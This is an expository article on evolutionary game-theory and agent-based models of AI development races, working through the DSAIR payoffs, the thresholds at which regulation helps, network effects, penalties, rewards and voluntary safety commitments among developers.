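# Agent-based and evolutionary simulations of AI development races

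## How the models represent a race between developers

Agent-based and evolutionary simulations of AI development races model a population of developers racing to build a valuable AI system. The developers may stand for companies, laboratories or states. Each one either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or skips them and moves faster. Every so often, one developer compares itself with another and may copy what the other does. Researchers use the models to work out when the population ends up skipping precautions, and whether the developers themselves would have earned more if they had all followed them.

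The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population when players copy the more successful ones more often. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with a paper on contests between animals, as The Anh Han (2023) recounts in *Evolutionary game theory*. Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, co-authored nearly all the race models described below.

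Modellers turned to theory because there is little evidence on how developers trade safety for speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues proposed what became the standard model in a 2019 preprint, *To regulate or not*. The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, justifies the theoretical approach on the grounds that there is "no easy access to data" on the alleged race. The preprint also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can predict a technology's impact well until it is far developed and in wide use. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, still describe the direct empirical evidence as limited, which is why they ran their own experiment.

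*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model with fully rational teams. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, more teams, more enmity between teams and more knowledge of capabilities mostly raise the chance of disaster. Developers in the evolutionary models follow a fixed strategy until they happen to copy another, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

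### Rounds, income and the prize

The standard model is called DSAIR, short for "domain supremacy through AI race". In its basic form, two developers race at a time, and a race at the ordinary pace takes W rounds of development. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) make the length random in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. After each round, the race continues with probability ω, so the average length is W = 1/(1 − ω). An average of 100 rounds corresponds to a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

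In every round, each developer picks one of two actions. SAFE means following the precautions, which costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE means skipping them, for instance by leaving out some tests, which costs nothing and moves the developer forward at speed s > 1, called the speed advantage. A developer who always picks UNSAFE therefore finishes in W/s rounds.

Each round, the two developers split the market for intermediate AI products, worth b, in proportion to their speeds. The developer that finishes the race first also wins a prize B, which the two share if they finish together.

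UNSAFE work carries two risks. In each round, the market finds out about an UNSAFE developer with probability p_fo and shuns its product. The developer then earns nothing that round, and a rival who escapes detection takes all of b, but the developer keeps its place in the race and can still win the prize. The second risk is a disaster, which wipes out everything the developer has gained. Its probability is the disaster risk p_r multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer was UNSAFE, so a developer that was UNSAFE in half the rounds faces a probability of p_r/2. In the baseline model, the loss falls only on the developer who took the risk, and the payoffs do not include effects on anyone outside the race.

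The payoffs for a single round follow from these rules. Rows show the developer's own action.

| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

The last entry in the table is the payoff to an UNSAFE developer facing another UNSAFE developer. The developer earns something only if it escapes detection, which has probability 1 − p_fo. It then gets half of b if its rival also escapes and all of b if its rival is caught. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − p_fo)·[(1 − p_fo)·b/2 + p_fo·b], which simplifies to that entry.

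With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the four entries are 1 and 0.6 in the SAFE row and 2.4 and 2 in the UNSAFE row. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment faced exactly these round payoffs. UNSAFE gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two UNSAFE developers earn more than two SAFE ones. A single round therefore contains no conflict between private and joint interest, so any conflict has to come from the disaster risk.

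### Strategies and payoffs over a whole race

A strategy determines a developer's action in every round. AS ("always safe") always plays SAFE, and AU ("always unsafe") always plays UNSAFE. CS ("conditionally safe") plays SAFE in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. It is the race version of tit-for-tat, a strategy well known for sustaining cooperation in repeated games.

Han and colleagues score each strategy by its average payoff per round. Write π_SU for the one-round payoff of a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE one, and likewise for the other three pairings. Then:

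| | Against AS | Against AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
| **AU** | (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)·(sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

Two AS developers finish together and split the prize. An AS developer who meets an AU developer always loses the race and keeps only its income from each round. If no disaster occurs, the AU developer wins the whole prize, B, in W/s rounds, an average of sB/W per round.

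Now let W = 100 and B = 10,000, with the other values as before. Han and colleagues use these settings for many of their illustrations, though usually with some detection. The prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a round income of 4, so this is an early race, meaning one in which the final prize outweighs the income earned during the race. Even certain detection in every round would lower the payoff of AU against AS only from 152.4(1 − p_r) to 150(1 − p_r).

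| Average payoff per round | Formula | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS against AS | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| AS against AU | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AU against AS | 152.4(1 − p_r) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| AU against AU | 77(1 − p_r) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Kind of game | | no dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | stag hunt |

At a disaster risk of 0.2, a developer does better with the faster strategy, AU (always unsafe), than with AS (always safe), whichever of the two its rival plays. Two AU developers also do better than two AS developers.

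At 0.6, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. AU still gives the higher payoff against either rival (61.0 versus 51, and 30.8 versus 0.6), but if both developers choose it, each gets 30.8 instead of the 51 each would get if neither did.

At 0.9, AU no longer does better than AS against an AS rival, since AU earns 15.2 and AS earns 51. Against an AU rival, however, AS still earns only 0.6, while AU earns 7.7. Each developer therefore does best by choosing the same strategy as its rival. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) classify this ordering of payoffs as a stag hunt in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. A stag hunt is a game with two stable outcomes, one of which is better for everyone.

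Dividing payoffs by the number of rounds makes joint corner-cutting look considerably more profitable. Over a complete race, two AS developers earn 5,100 each in 100 rounds, while two AU developers earn about 5,133(1 − p_r) each in 67 rounds. Joint corner-cutting therefore barely increases total payoffs, even with no risk of disaster, and the higher figure of 77 per round comes almost entirely from finishing sooner. Finishing sooner is a real gain if a team can go straight on to another race, but much less of one if there is only a single prize. Fernández Domingos and Han used total payoffs in the evolutionary model that accompanied their experiment.

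Retaliation does little for CS in an early race. After its first SAFE round against AU, CS plays UNSAFE for the rest of the race and moves at the same speed as AU, so it never makes up the half-step it lost at the start, and AU takes the whole prize. With the numbers above, CS averages about 2 per round against AU, compared with 0.6 for AS. AU earns 152.0(1 − p_r) against CS and 152.4(1 − p_r) against AS. The formula applies no disaster risk to CS in this pairing, although CS plays UNSAFE in all but one round, because Han and colleagues, in the incentives paper, tie the risk to the winner's omissions, and CS does not win. Tit-for-tat works in ordinary repeated games because a player can punish a defector for as long as the game lasts, but in this race a one-round head start decides nearly the whole outcome.

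### How strategies spread

The payoff table describes pairs of developers. To model a whole population, Han and colleagues take 100 developers who are well mixed, meaning that each is equally likely to race any other, and give each developer its average payoff over all possible rivals. At a disaster risk of 0.6, for example, a single AU developer among 99 AS developers earns 61.0, while the others average 50.5.

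Copying follows the Fermi rule, which Traulsen and colleagues borrowed from statistical physics. A randomly chosen player with payoff f_A looks at another player with payoff f_B and adopts that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The selection intensity β sets how strongly copying depends on the difference in payoff. At β = 0 a player copies with a probability of one half, whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1 a player copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and at β = 1 with near certainty. The rule allows mistakes, since at β = 0.1 a player still copies someone who earns 10 less 27% of the time.

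Copying alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so the model adds random changes in which a player switches strategy regardless of payoff. Han and colleagues assume these changes are so rare that each strategy introduced this way either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next change occurs. The population is therefore nearly always uniform and jumps from one strategy to another, for example from all-AS to all-AU and then to all-CS.

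What remains is to find how likely each jump is. The fixation probability is the chance that a single player using strategy A, in a population of Z players who otherwise all use B, ends up converting everyone:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i=1}^{Z−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} e^(−β[P_A(j) − P_B(j)])),

where P_A(j) and P_B(j) are the average payoffs when j players use A. If payoffs make no difference, ρ is 1/Z, or one in a hundred here. That is the case between AS and CS, which behave identically when they meet.

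For the worked example with only AS and AU present and β = 0.1, the formula gives a lone AU developer about a 65% chance of taking over an AS population when p_r = 0.6. The chance of a lone AS developer taking over an AU population is less than one in 10^80. At p_r = 0.9, the population tends to move from AU to AS instead, but slowly. AS earns more than AU only once at least 18 of the 100 developers follow it, and a lone AS developer passes that threshold and takes over the whole population in about one in 6,600 attempts. A lone AU developer takes over an AS population in fewer than one in 10^60 attempts.

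Han and colleagues use the fixation probabilities to compute the long-run share of time that the population spends in each uniform state. In the last example, that share is practically 100% for AS. But it does not measure how long the population takes to change. If the population started out all-AU at p_r = 0.9, thousands of safe newcomers would fail before it changed.

A quicker test compares only the direction of the jumps. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if A is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse. In a large population this holds when

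π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB,

that is, when A earns more than B in a population split evenly between them. AS therefore has to satisfy 51 + 0.6 > 229.4(1 − p_r), which it does at p_r = 0.9 and fails to do at 0.6. It also fails at 0.7, where the game is already a stag hunt: two AS developers earn 51 each and two AU developers 23.1, yet the sums are 51.6 for AS and 68.8 for AU, and the population settles on AU. The thresholds that decide when unsafe racing calls for regulation combine this inequality with a plain comparison of all-AS against all-AU.

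### Calculation and agent-by-agent simulation

Everything above can be calculated without simulating a race, because the number of players using A fully describes the state of a well-mixed population. Payoffs can be hard to derive for strategies that react to the rival, so Fernández Domingos and Han estimated those from 10,000 simulated races per pairing before calculating the population dynamics.

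The shortcut fails when developers are connected in a network and race only against their neighbours. The outcome then depends on which developers play AU and whom they are connected to, and there are 2^100 ways to assign two strategies to 100 developers. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) therefore simulated each developer individually in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They assigned each one AS or AU at random and left out CS. In each generation, every developer races against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. One randomly chosen developer then compares itself with a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule. They repeated this until the mix of strategies settled, with β = 1 and populations of 100 to 1,024.

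As a check, the simulation was first run with every developer connected to every other, and it reproduced the pattern that Han and colleagues had calculated. Adding up payoffs across neighbours introduces an effect that the well-mixed model lacks. A developer with many connections takes part in many races at once and can outscore a neighbour with few connections for that reason alone, so others are more likely to copy its strategy.

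## When unsafe racing calls for regulation

In the DSAIR model, regulation can help the racers only when the behaviour that spreads by copying earns them less than the alternative would. Two comparisons between the always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU) strategies identify these cases. If an all-AS population earns more than an all-AU population, the racers would do better if all were safe. If AS is also risk-dominant over AU, safety spreads without intervention.

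### The two thresholds in an early race

In an early race, the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Payoffs here are in units of B/(2W), a safe racer's half of the prize per round. Two AS developers earn 1 each when they race each other, and AS earns 0 against AU. AU earns 2s(1 − p_r) against AS and s(1 − p_r) against another AU.

All-AS therefore earns more than all-AU when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to

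p_r > 1 − 1/s.

AS is risk-dominant when its two payoffs add up to more than AU's two, so when 1 + 0 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Including the round income raises the first to 0.34 and leaves the second at 0.78.

| Zone | Disaster risk (s = 1.5) | Racers earn more if all play | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (III) | below 0.33 | AU | AU |
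| Dilemma (II) | 0.33 to 0.78 | AS | AU |
| Compliance (I) | above 0.78 | AS | AS |

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the dilemma zone, which contains two games. Against an always-safe (AS) rival, an always-unsafe (AU) player earns 152.4(1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk of disaster, and an AS player earns 51. AU therefore does better until p_r reaches about 0.67, and up to that point the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78 it is a stag hunt, a coordination problem in which neither player in a safe pair gains by switching to AU, yet imitation still leads the population to AU.

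In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find much the same division among fully rational firms. When risk is low relative to the profit from further development, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. At s = 3 they are 0.67 and 0.89, so even at a 60% chance of disaster, the racers would be better off if they all cut corners. This odd result comes from scoring payoffs per round, which rewards AU developers for the time they save. Total payoffs are the better measure when there is only one prize. Using them lowers the thresholds at s = 1.5 to about 0.01 and 0.66, and the innovation zone almost disappears.

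### More than two teams

Han and colleagues also let N teams race at once. An AS team now gets a share of the prize, 1/N, only if all the others are safe too. An AU team shares the prize only with other AU teams, so it gets all of it when it is alone, half when there are two, and so on. Adding up these cases gives the harmonic number H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and AS is risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

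| Teams | Safety is better for the racers above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The first threshold doesn't change as teams are added, because all-AS and all-AU populations both split the prize N ways. The second rises because one unsafe team is enough to leave every safe team with nothing, and each added team might be unsafe. With five teams, nearly the whole range above 0.33 is a dilemma.

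Adding competitors also makes the race less safe in economic models that assume rational firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the case where every additional laboratory brings its own hazard. Each laboratory may then devote less of its computing power to research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

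### Late races

A late race lasts so long that the prize hardly counts. Over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds 0.01 per round to an income of 4. Two AS developers earn b/2 − c each, two AU developers earn (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)·b/2, and safety is better for the racers when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

The speed advantage no longer matters, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly however fast they go. Detection now lowers the disaster risk above which safety is better for the racers. With b = 4 and c = 1, this threshold falls from 0.5 without detection to 0.22 when p_fo = 0.6. Once p_fo passes 0.71, safety is better for the racers at any disaster risk.

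Detection has an even stronger effect on which strategy spreads. Cimpeanu and colleagues use p_fo = 0.6, p_r = 0.1 and s = 1.5 for some of their late races. With these values, AS earns 1 against AS and 2.04 against AU, because it collects the whole market whenever its rival gets caught. AU earns only 0.86 against AS and 1.15 against another AU. AS spreads because it does better against either rival, even though two AU developers would earn more than two AS developers. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the safe action takes the place of defection. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement in this part of the late race, and that enforcing safety would be over-regulation.

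For example, suppose the disaster risk is 0.4. At p_fo = 0.9, the population is never all-AU, which is better for the developers because two AU developers would earn only 0.23 each. At p_fo = 0.1, two AU developers would each earn 1.19, more than the 1 that safe developers earn, but the population is all-AU only 13% of the time.

The low-detection case is weaker than it looks because its formula exempts CS, the strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival, from the disaster risk. AU is risk-dominant over AS in this case, but CS keeps it rare. Losing a half-step at the start barely lowers CS's payoff when the prize is negligible, so with the exemption CS earns about 1.98 against AU, while AU earns 1.19 against CS. If CS faced the same risk as AU, it would earn 1.19 too. The sums that decide risk-dominance would then be 2.19 for CS and 2.38 for AU, so AU would be risk-dominant over CS.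 The example with p_fo = 0.6 does not involve CS, so this problem does not affect it.

In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, three of the modellers base policy advice on the contrast between early and late races. They recommend regulating "AI sprints" first and warn that regulation could stifle "AI marathons". A regulator following this advice would need to know how long a race will last, which is hard to tell while it is under way.

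### Unequal connections

The thresholds assume that every developer is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared that arrangement with three kinds of network: a square lattice of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, and two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 developers, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many. Both kinds of scale-free network averaged four links per developer, but in one of them a developer's rivals were much more likely to be rivals of each other.

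The lattice had almost no effect on unsafe work. Both scale-free networks reduced it in the early dilemma zone, and the one with more tightly clustered rivals reduced it further, but neither eliminated it. In late races, the scale-free networks increased unsafe work where such work raised the racers' payoffs, and occasionally where it lowered them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that inequality between firms lessens the need for regulation, but this result depends on how they count payoffs. Because payoffs add up across races, a hub with 50 rivals can win 50 prizes, and its neighbours copy its strategy. When they divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the lattice. The finding may therefore apply better to companies that compete in many separate markets than to a contest for one dominant system, where a company wins the same prize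 however many rivals it has.

They also tested the effect of a committed minority by making some developers play AS permanently, starting with the best connected. In the early dilemma zone, at p_r = 0.5, unsafe work fell sharply as the hubs converted and then levelled off. In the innovation zone, at p_r = 0.1, it fell more gradually. Late races were far more sensitive to committed developers, and a single one in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. This benefited the racers at p_r = 0.3 but left them worse off at p_r = 0.1. But in a well-mixed population, committing 10% of developers to safety had very little effect on the rest.

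### Harm outside the race

The Conversation article gives autonomous weapons and discrimination against disadvantaged communities as reasons to regulate AI. Those harms fall largely on people who do not develop AI, and the model's measure of social welfare leaves them out.

Adding them takes one extra term. Suppose a disaster costs outsiders h for each racer, and let v be a safe racer's payoff in an early race. An all-AU population then produces (1 − p_r)sv − p_r·h per racer, and safety is better overall when

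p_r > (s − 1)v/(sv + h).

When h = 0, this is the old threshold, 1 − 1/s. Han and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it makes a large difference at s = 1.5.

| Outside harm per racer | Safety is better overall above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| v | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 10v | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 100v | 0.005 | 0.78 |

The second threshold stays the same because developers copy whoever earns more, and earnings don't include outsiders' losses. With harm of 10v, the dilemma zone runs from 0.04 to 0.78 and covers most of the former innovation zone. The case for encouraging risk late in the race is even easier to overturn. At p_r = 0.4 and p_fo = 0.1, the harm to outsiders cancels out the racers' gain from unsafe work once a disaster's harm reaches about half of what a safe racer earns.

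Outsiders also benefit when AI arrives sooner, for example through better cancer diagnosis, which the modellers mention. If outsiders gained as much as the racers, v would in effect double, and the threshold for the same harm would rise from 0.04 to 0.08. Moderate public benefits therefore still leave the innovation zone small when the harm from a disaster would be many times larger than the prize.

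Damage to rivals, which Han and colleagues consider in an appendix to the 2020 paper, has a similar effect if it is a fixed amount. If each AU developer's disaster reduces its rival's payoff by h, the first threshold falls exactly as in the table. The second again stays at 0.78, because AS and AU developers facing an AU rival lose the same amount on average. If a disaster instead wipes out both racers' gains, two AU developers keep their winnings only if neither causes a disaster. The dilemma zone then runs from 0.18 to 0.71, assuming the two risks are independent.

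### What rational developers would do

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2026) argues that developers would not hold back even if they could foresee a shared catastrophe instead of just copying one another. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π it is safe. Otherwise both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. Both face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

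Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, but players deploy at a lower V. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.8, players deploy once V reaches 1.25, although they expect to lose by it until V reaches 26.25. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 51.25. A larger D widens the suicide region but does not raise the V at which players deploy.

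The cancellation depends on the follower facing the same catastrophe even if it holds back, because its rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at the choice before a race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models differ in whether one player's restraint can affect what the other does.

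*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. At low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate hazard, both are possible, and at high hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium. The pattern resembles the three zones, except that in the middle range the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took social losses into account. It becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

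Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' findings are closer to Tan's. They find that above a critical number of firms, every firm races even though it expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower itself.

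As in DSAIR, racers in these models can end up worse off through racing, and most of the models also omit effects on the public. Gan compares racing with a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, ignoring consumers and all other outside losses. In an illustrative scenario where racing is assumed, not estimated, to carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, the rule would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance to about 4%. The laboratories' own interests are enough to justify a much slower pace in that scenario.

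### Speed without cutting corners, and unequal starts

In DSAIR, developers can go faster only by skipping precautions. Real developers can also buy more chips or hire better researchers, and a well-funded team might be both safer and faster than its rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues tried something similar by giving their committed safe developers extra speed, or so much money that others would always copy them. Both changes helped only slightly. The researchers say they limited developers to being always safe or always unsafe to keep the problem manageable, and they leave mixed strategies to later work.

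Resources matter more in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in one market and lower it in another. A model with a single speed advantage s cannot represent this possibility.

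The baseline also starts every race with both sides level. The network simulations partly address this limitation, since hubs have more races than other developers, but each race still begins with both sides at zero. In the restrained equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, only the leader holds back. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

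A developer may also believe that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. In Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out when the developer compares leading with following, and it becomes a reason to deploy sooner. In the example above, a developer that estimates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 78% would rather lead than follow, even if the AGI were worth nothing.

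## Penalties, rewards and voluntary commitments

In the dilemma zone, always-safe (AS) developers do badly because an always-unsafe (AU) rival beats them to the prize. In their incentives paper, Han and colleagues let a developer slow down a rival that cuts corners or speed up one that doesn't, but doing either also slows the developer itself.

### Penalties between rivals

A punishing developer, called PS, always plays SAFE. If its rival played UNSAFE in the previous round, PS reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. Against AU, PS therefore moves at 1 − s_α and AU at s − s_β. Han and colleagues have in mind punishments such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate with the offender.

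If the penalty reduces both speeds by at least s, neither side ever finishes. In units of a safe racer's half of the prize per round, PS then earns 1 against another PS and about 0 against AU, while AU earns 0 against PS and s(1 − p_r) against another AU. PS is therefore risk-dominant over AU when 1 > s(1 − p_r). This is also the condition for safety to be better for the racers, so PS is risk-dominant over AU throughout the dilemma zone. The punisher gives up almost nothing by halting the race, because a safe developer facing AU would have lost anyway.

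A weaker penalty may only delay AU's victory. If s = 1.5 and both sides lose 1 unit of speed, PS stops moving and AU wins after 198 rounds instead of 67. The threshold for PS to be risk-dominant falls from 0.78 to 0.60, but only because the model divides payoffs by the number of rounds. AU still collects the whole prize, so the penalty is not a deterrent if there is only one prize to win.

A penalty that slows the punisher slightly and its target heavily has the opposite problem, over-regulation. With s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, PS slows to 0.7 and AU to 0.5, so PS wins the race. PS then averages about 71.5 per round against AU, while two AU developers earn 77(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the disaster risk. Once p_r passes about 0.07, PS does better than AU against either opponent, and it spreads deep into the innovation zone. At a risk of 0.2, two PS developers earn 51 each, while two AU developers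 would earn 61.6 each.

### Rewards between rivals

A rewarding developer, RS, also plays SAFE throughout. It raises a safe rival's speed by s_β, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and gives up s_α of its own. Two rewarders help each other and both move at 1 + s_β − s_α. In an early race, RS is risk-dominant over AU when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

With s = 1.5, s_β = 3 and s_α = 1.5, two rewarders move at a speed of 2.5, and the threshold is 0.44, compared with 0.78 without rewards. Each rewarder earns 126 per round, more than each of two AU developers would earn even with no risk of disaster. With help this effective, mutual aid would be the racers' best outcome in every zone.

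RS does not last when developers copy each other's strategies. An AS developer accepts a rewarder's help without returning it, wins the race at speed 4 and earns 401 per round, so AS quickly replaces RS. AU can then replace AS, and RS can replace AU, which starts the cycle again. Rewarders are rare at any given time, but they turn unsafe populations into safe ones, which AS then takes over.

Punishers face a milder version of this problem. PS and AS behave identically when everyone is safe, so a population of punishers can drift to AS, which has no defence against AU. The table shows how often the population is all-AU in the long run. These frequencies are calculated from the model's formulas with a selection intensity of 0.01, the value used in most of the incentives paper.

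| Available alongside AS and AU | Time all-AU, p_r = 0.6 | Time all-AU, p_r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nearly 100% | 96% |
| PS, with a penalty that halts both racers | 99% | 31% |
| RS, with s_β = 3 and s_α = 1.5 | over 99% | 20% |

Punishment and reward both work well near the top of the dilemma zone but hardly at all at 0.6, even though PS and RS are risk-dominant over AU at both values. At 0.6, AU takes over an AS population far more easily than a single PS or RS player takes over an AU population. Risk dominance over AU is therefore not enough to make the population safe.

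Han and colleagues recommend penalties where the risk is known to be high. Where it is unknown, they think rewards are the safer choice, because rewards did not reduce unsafe work in the innovation zone. If developers can use either penalties or rewards, punishers tend to prevail, since they accept rewards without giving any.

### Commitments that bind only if both sides agree

A regulator that punishes all unsafe work needs to know which zone the race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues try to remove that need by letting developers choose whether they can be punished, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Before a race, each of the two developers decides whether to sign a pledge to play SAFE. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished.

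| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If either refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | yes | SAFE | UNSAFE |
| PS | yes | SAFE, and punishes a rival that cheats | UNSAFE |
| AU-in | yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| AS-out | no | – | SAFE |
| AU-out | no | – | UNSAFE |

AU-out wins in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the rest of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone. In all three zones, the racers thus end up with the behaviour that earns them the most.

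PS succeeds against AU-out without punishing it. When AU-out refuses to sign, PS cuts corners too, and both earn 77(1 − p_r). When two PS developers meet, they both sign, play SAFE and earn 51 each. PS therefore does better than AU-out when the risk p_r is above about 0.34, the same threshold above which safety is better for the racers. Punishment is still needed against AU-in, which signs to exploit those who keep their word.

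Han and colleagues compare this arrangement with punishment alone, setting s_β to 1. When punishing does the punisher little harm (s_α = 0.3), punishment alone suppresses unsafe work in much of the innovation zone, whereas commitments do not, because AU-out players never commit. When punishing does the punisher more harm (s_α = 1), punishment alone leaves much of the dilemma zone unsafe. Commitments reduce unsafe work there, though some cheats may survive.

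An institution can also punish unsafe developers, so that their rivals don't have to sacrifice anything to do it. Slowing every unsafe developer brings back over-regulation, but slowing only those that break a pledge improves safety in the dilemma zone without changing behaviour elsewhere. Cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduces the over-regulation but also weakens the effect in the dilemma zone.

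### What the commitments depend on

In the model, a developer always sees whether its rival cheated in the previous round, but real breaches may stay hidden. Suppose a developer that cheats is detected with probability q, in which case it earns nothing, and otherwise goes unnoticed for the whole race. Among honest signatories, its expected payoff from cheating is (1 − q)·152.4(1 − p_r), where p_r is the disaster risk, compared with 51 for keeping its word. To deter cheating, q must exceed about 44% when the disaster risk is 0.4, and about 16% when it is 0.6.

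The punishment must also make the cheat lose the race. With s_α = s_β = 1, a cheat still wins after 198 rounds. Its total payoff is about 10,800(1 − p_r), compared with 5,100 for an honest signatory. If there is only one prize, cheating therefore gives the higher payoff until the risk p_r reaches about 0.53. The penalty with s_α = 0.3 avoids this problem because the cheat comes second.

Leaving non-signatories unpunished is harmless only if a disaster hurts nobody outside the race. If the harm to outsiders is ten times what a safe racer earns, safe development is better overall once the risk of disaster reaches 0.04, but developers start signing and complying only at a risk of about 0.34. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) acknowledge in *Both eyes open* that voluntary agreements ignore harm to outsiders, so they cannot replace government targets where that harm matters.

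Larger races may be harder to settle with pledges, because if a pledge takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal releases all the others. Han and colleagues model only pairs, though they expect similar results for larger groups.

The voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump in September 2026 meets these conditions only in part. It originally had no deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make breaches easier to see, but the accord sets no date for them to finish. It also has no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six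 Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In the model, a pledge without a penalty gives no protection against AU-in. Companies may still fear damage to their reputations, which Han and colleagues suggest as one way to punish violators. The White House was also considering binding rules when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Paying regulators to be strict

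Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor may have little to gain from being strict. Bova and colleagues study this problem in "regulatory markets", a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that are likely to judge them favourably.

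The model adds 50 regulators to a version of DSAIR with 50 companies. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more per company than a careless one and has a 60% chance of catching unsafe work, while a careless one catches nothing. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see whether their regulator is careful before they choose whether to work safely. Their strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or "conditional", which means safe only under a careful regulator.

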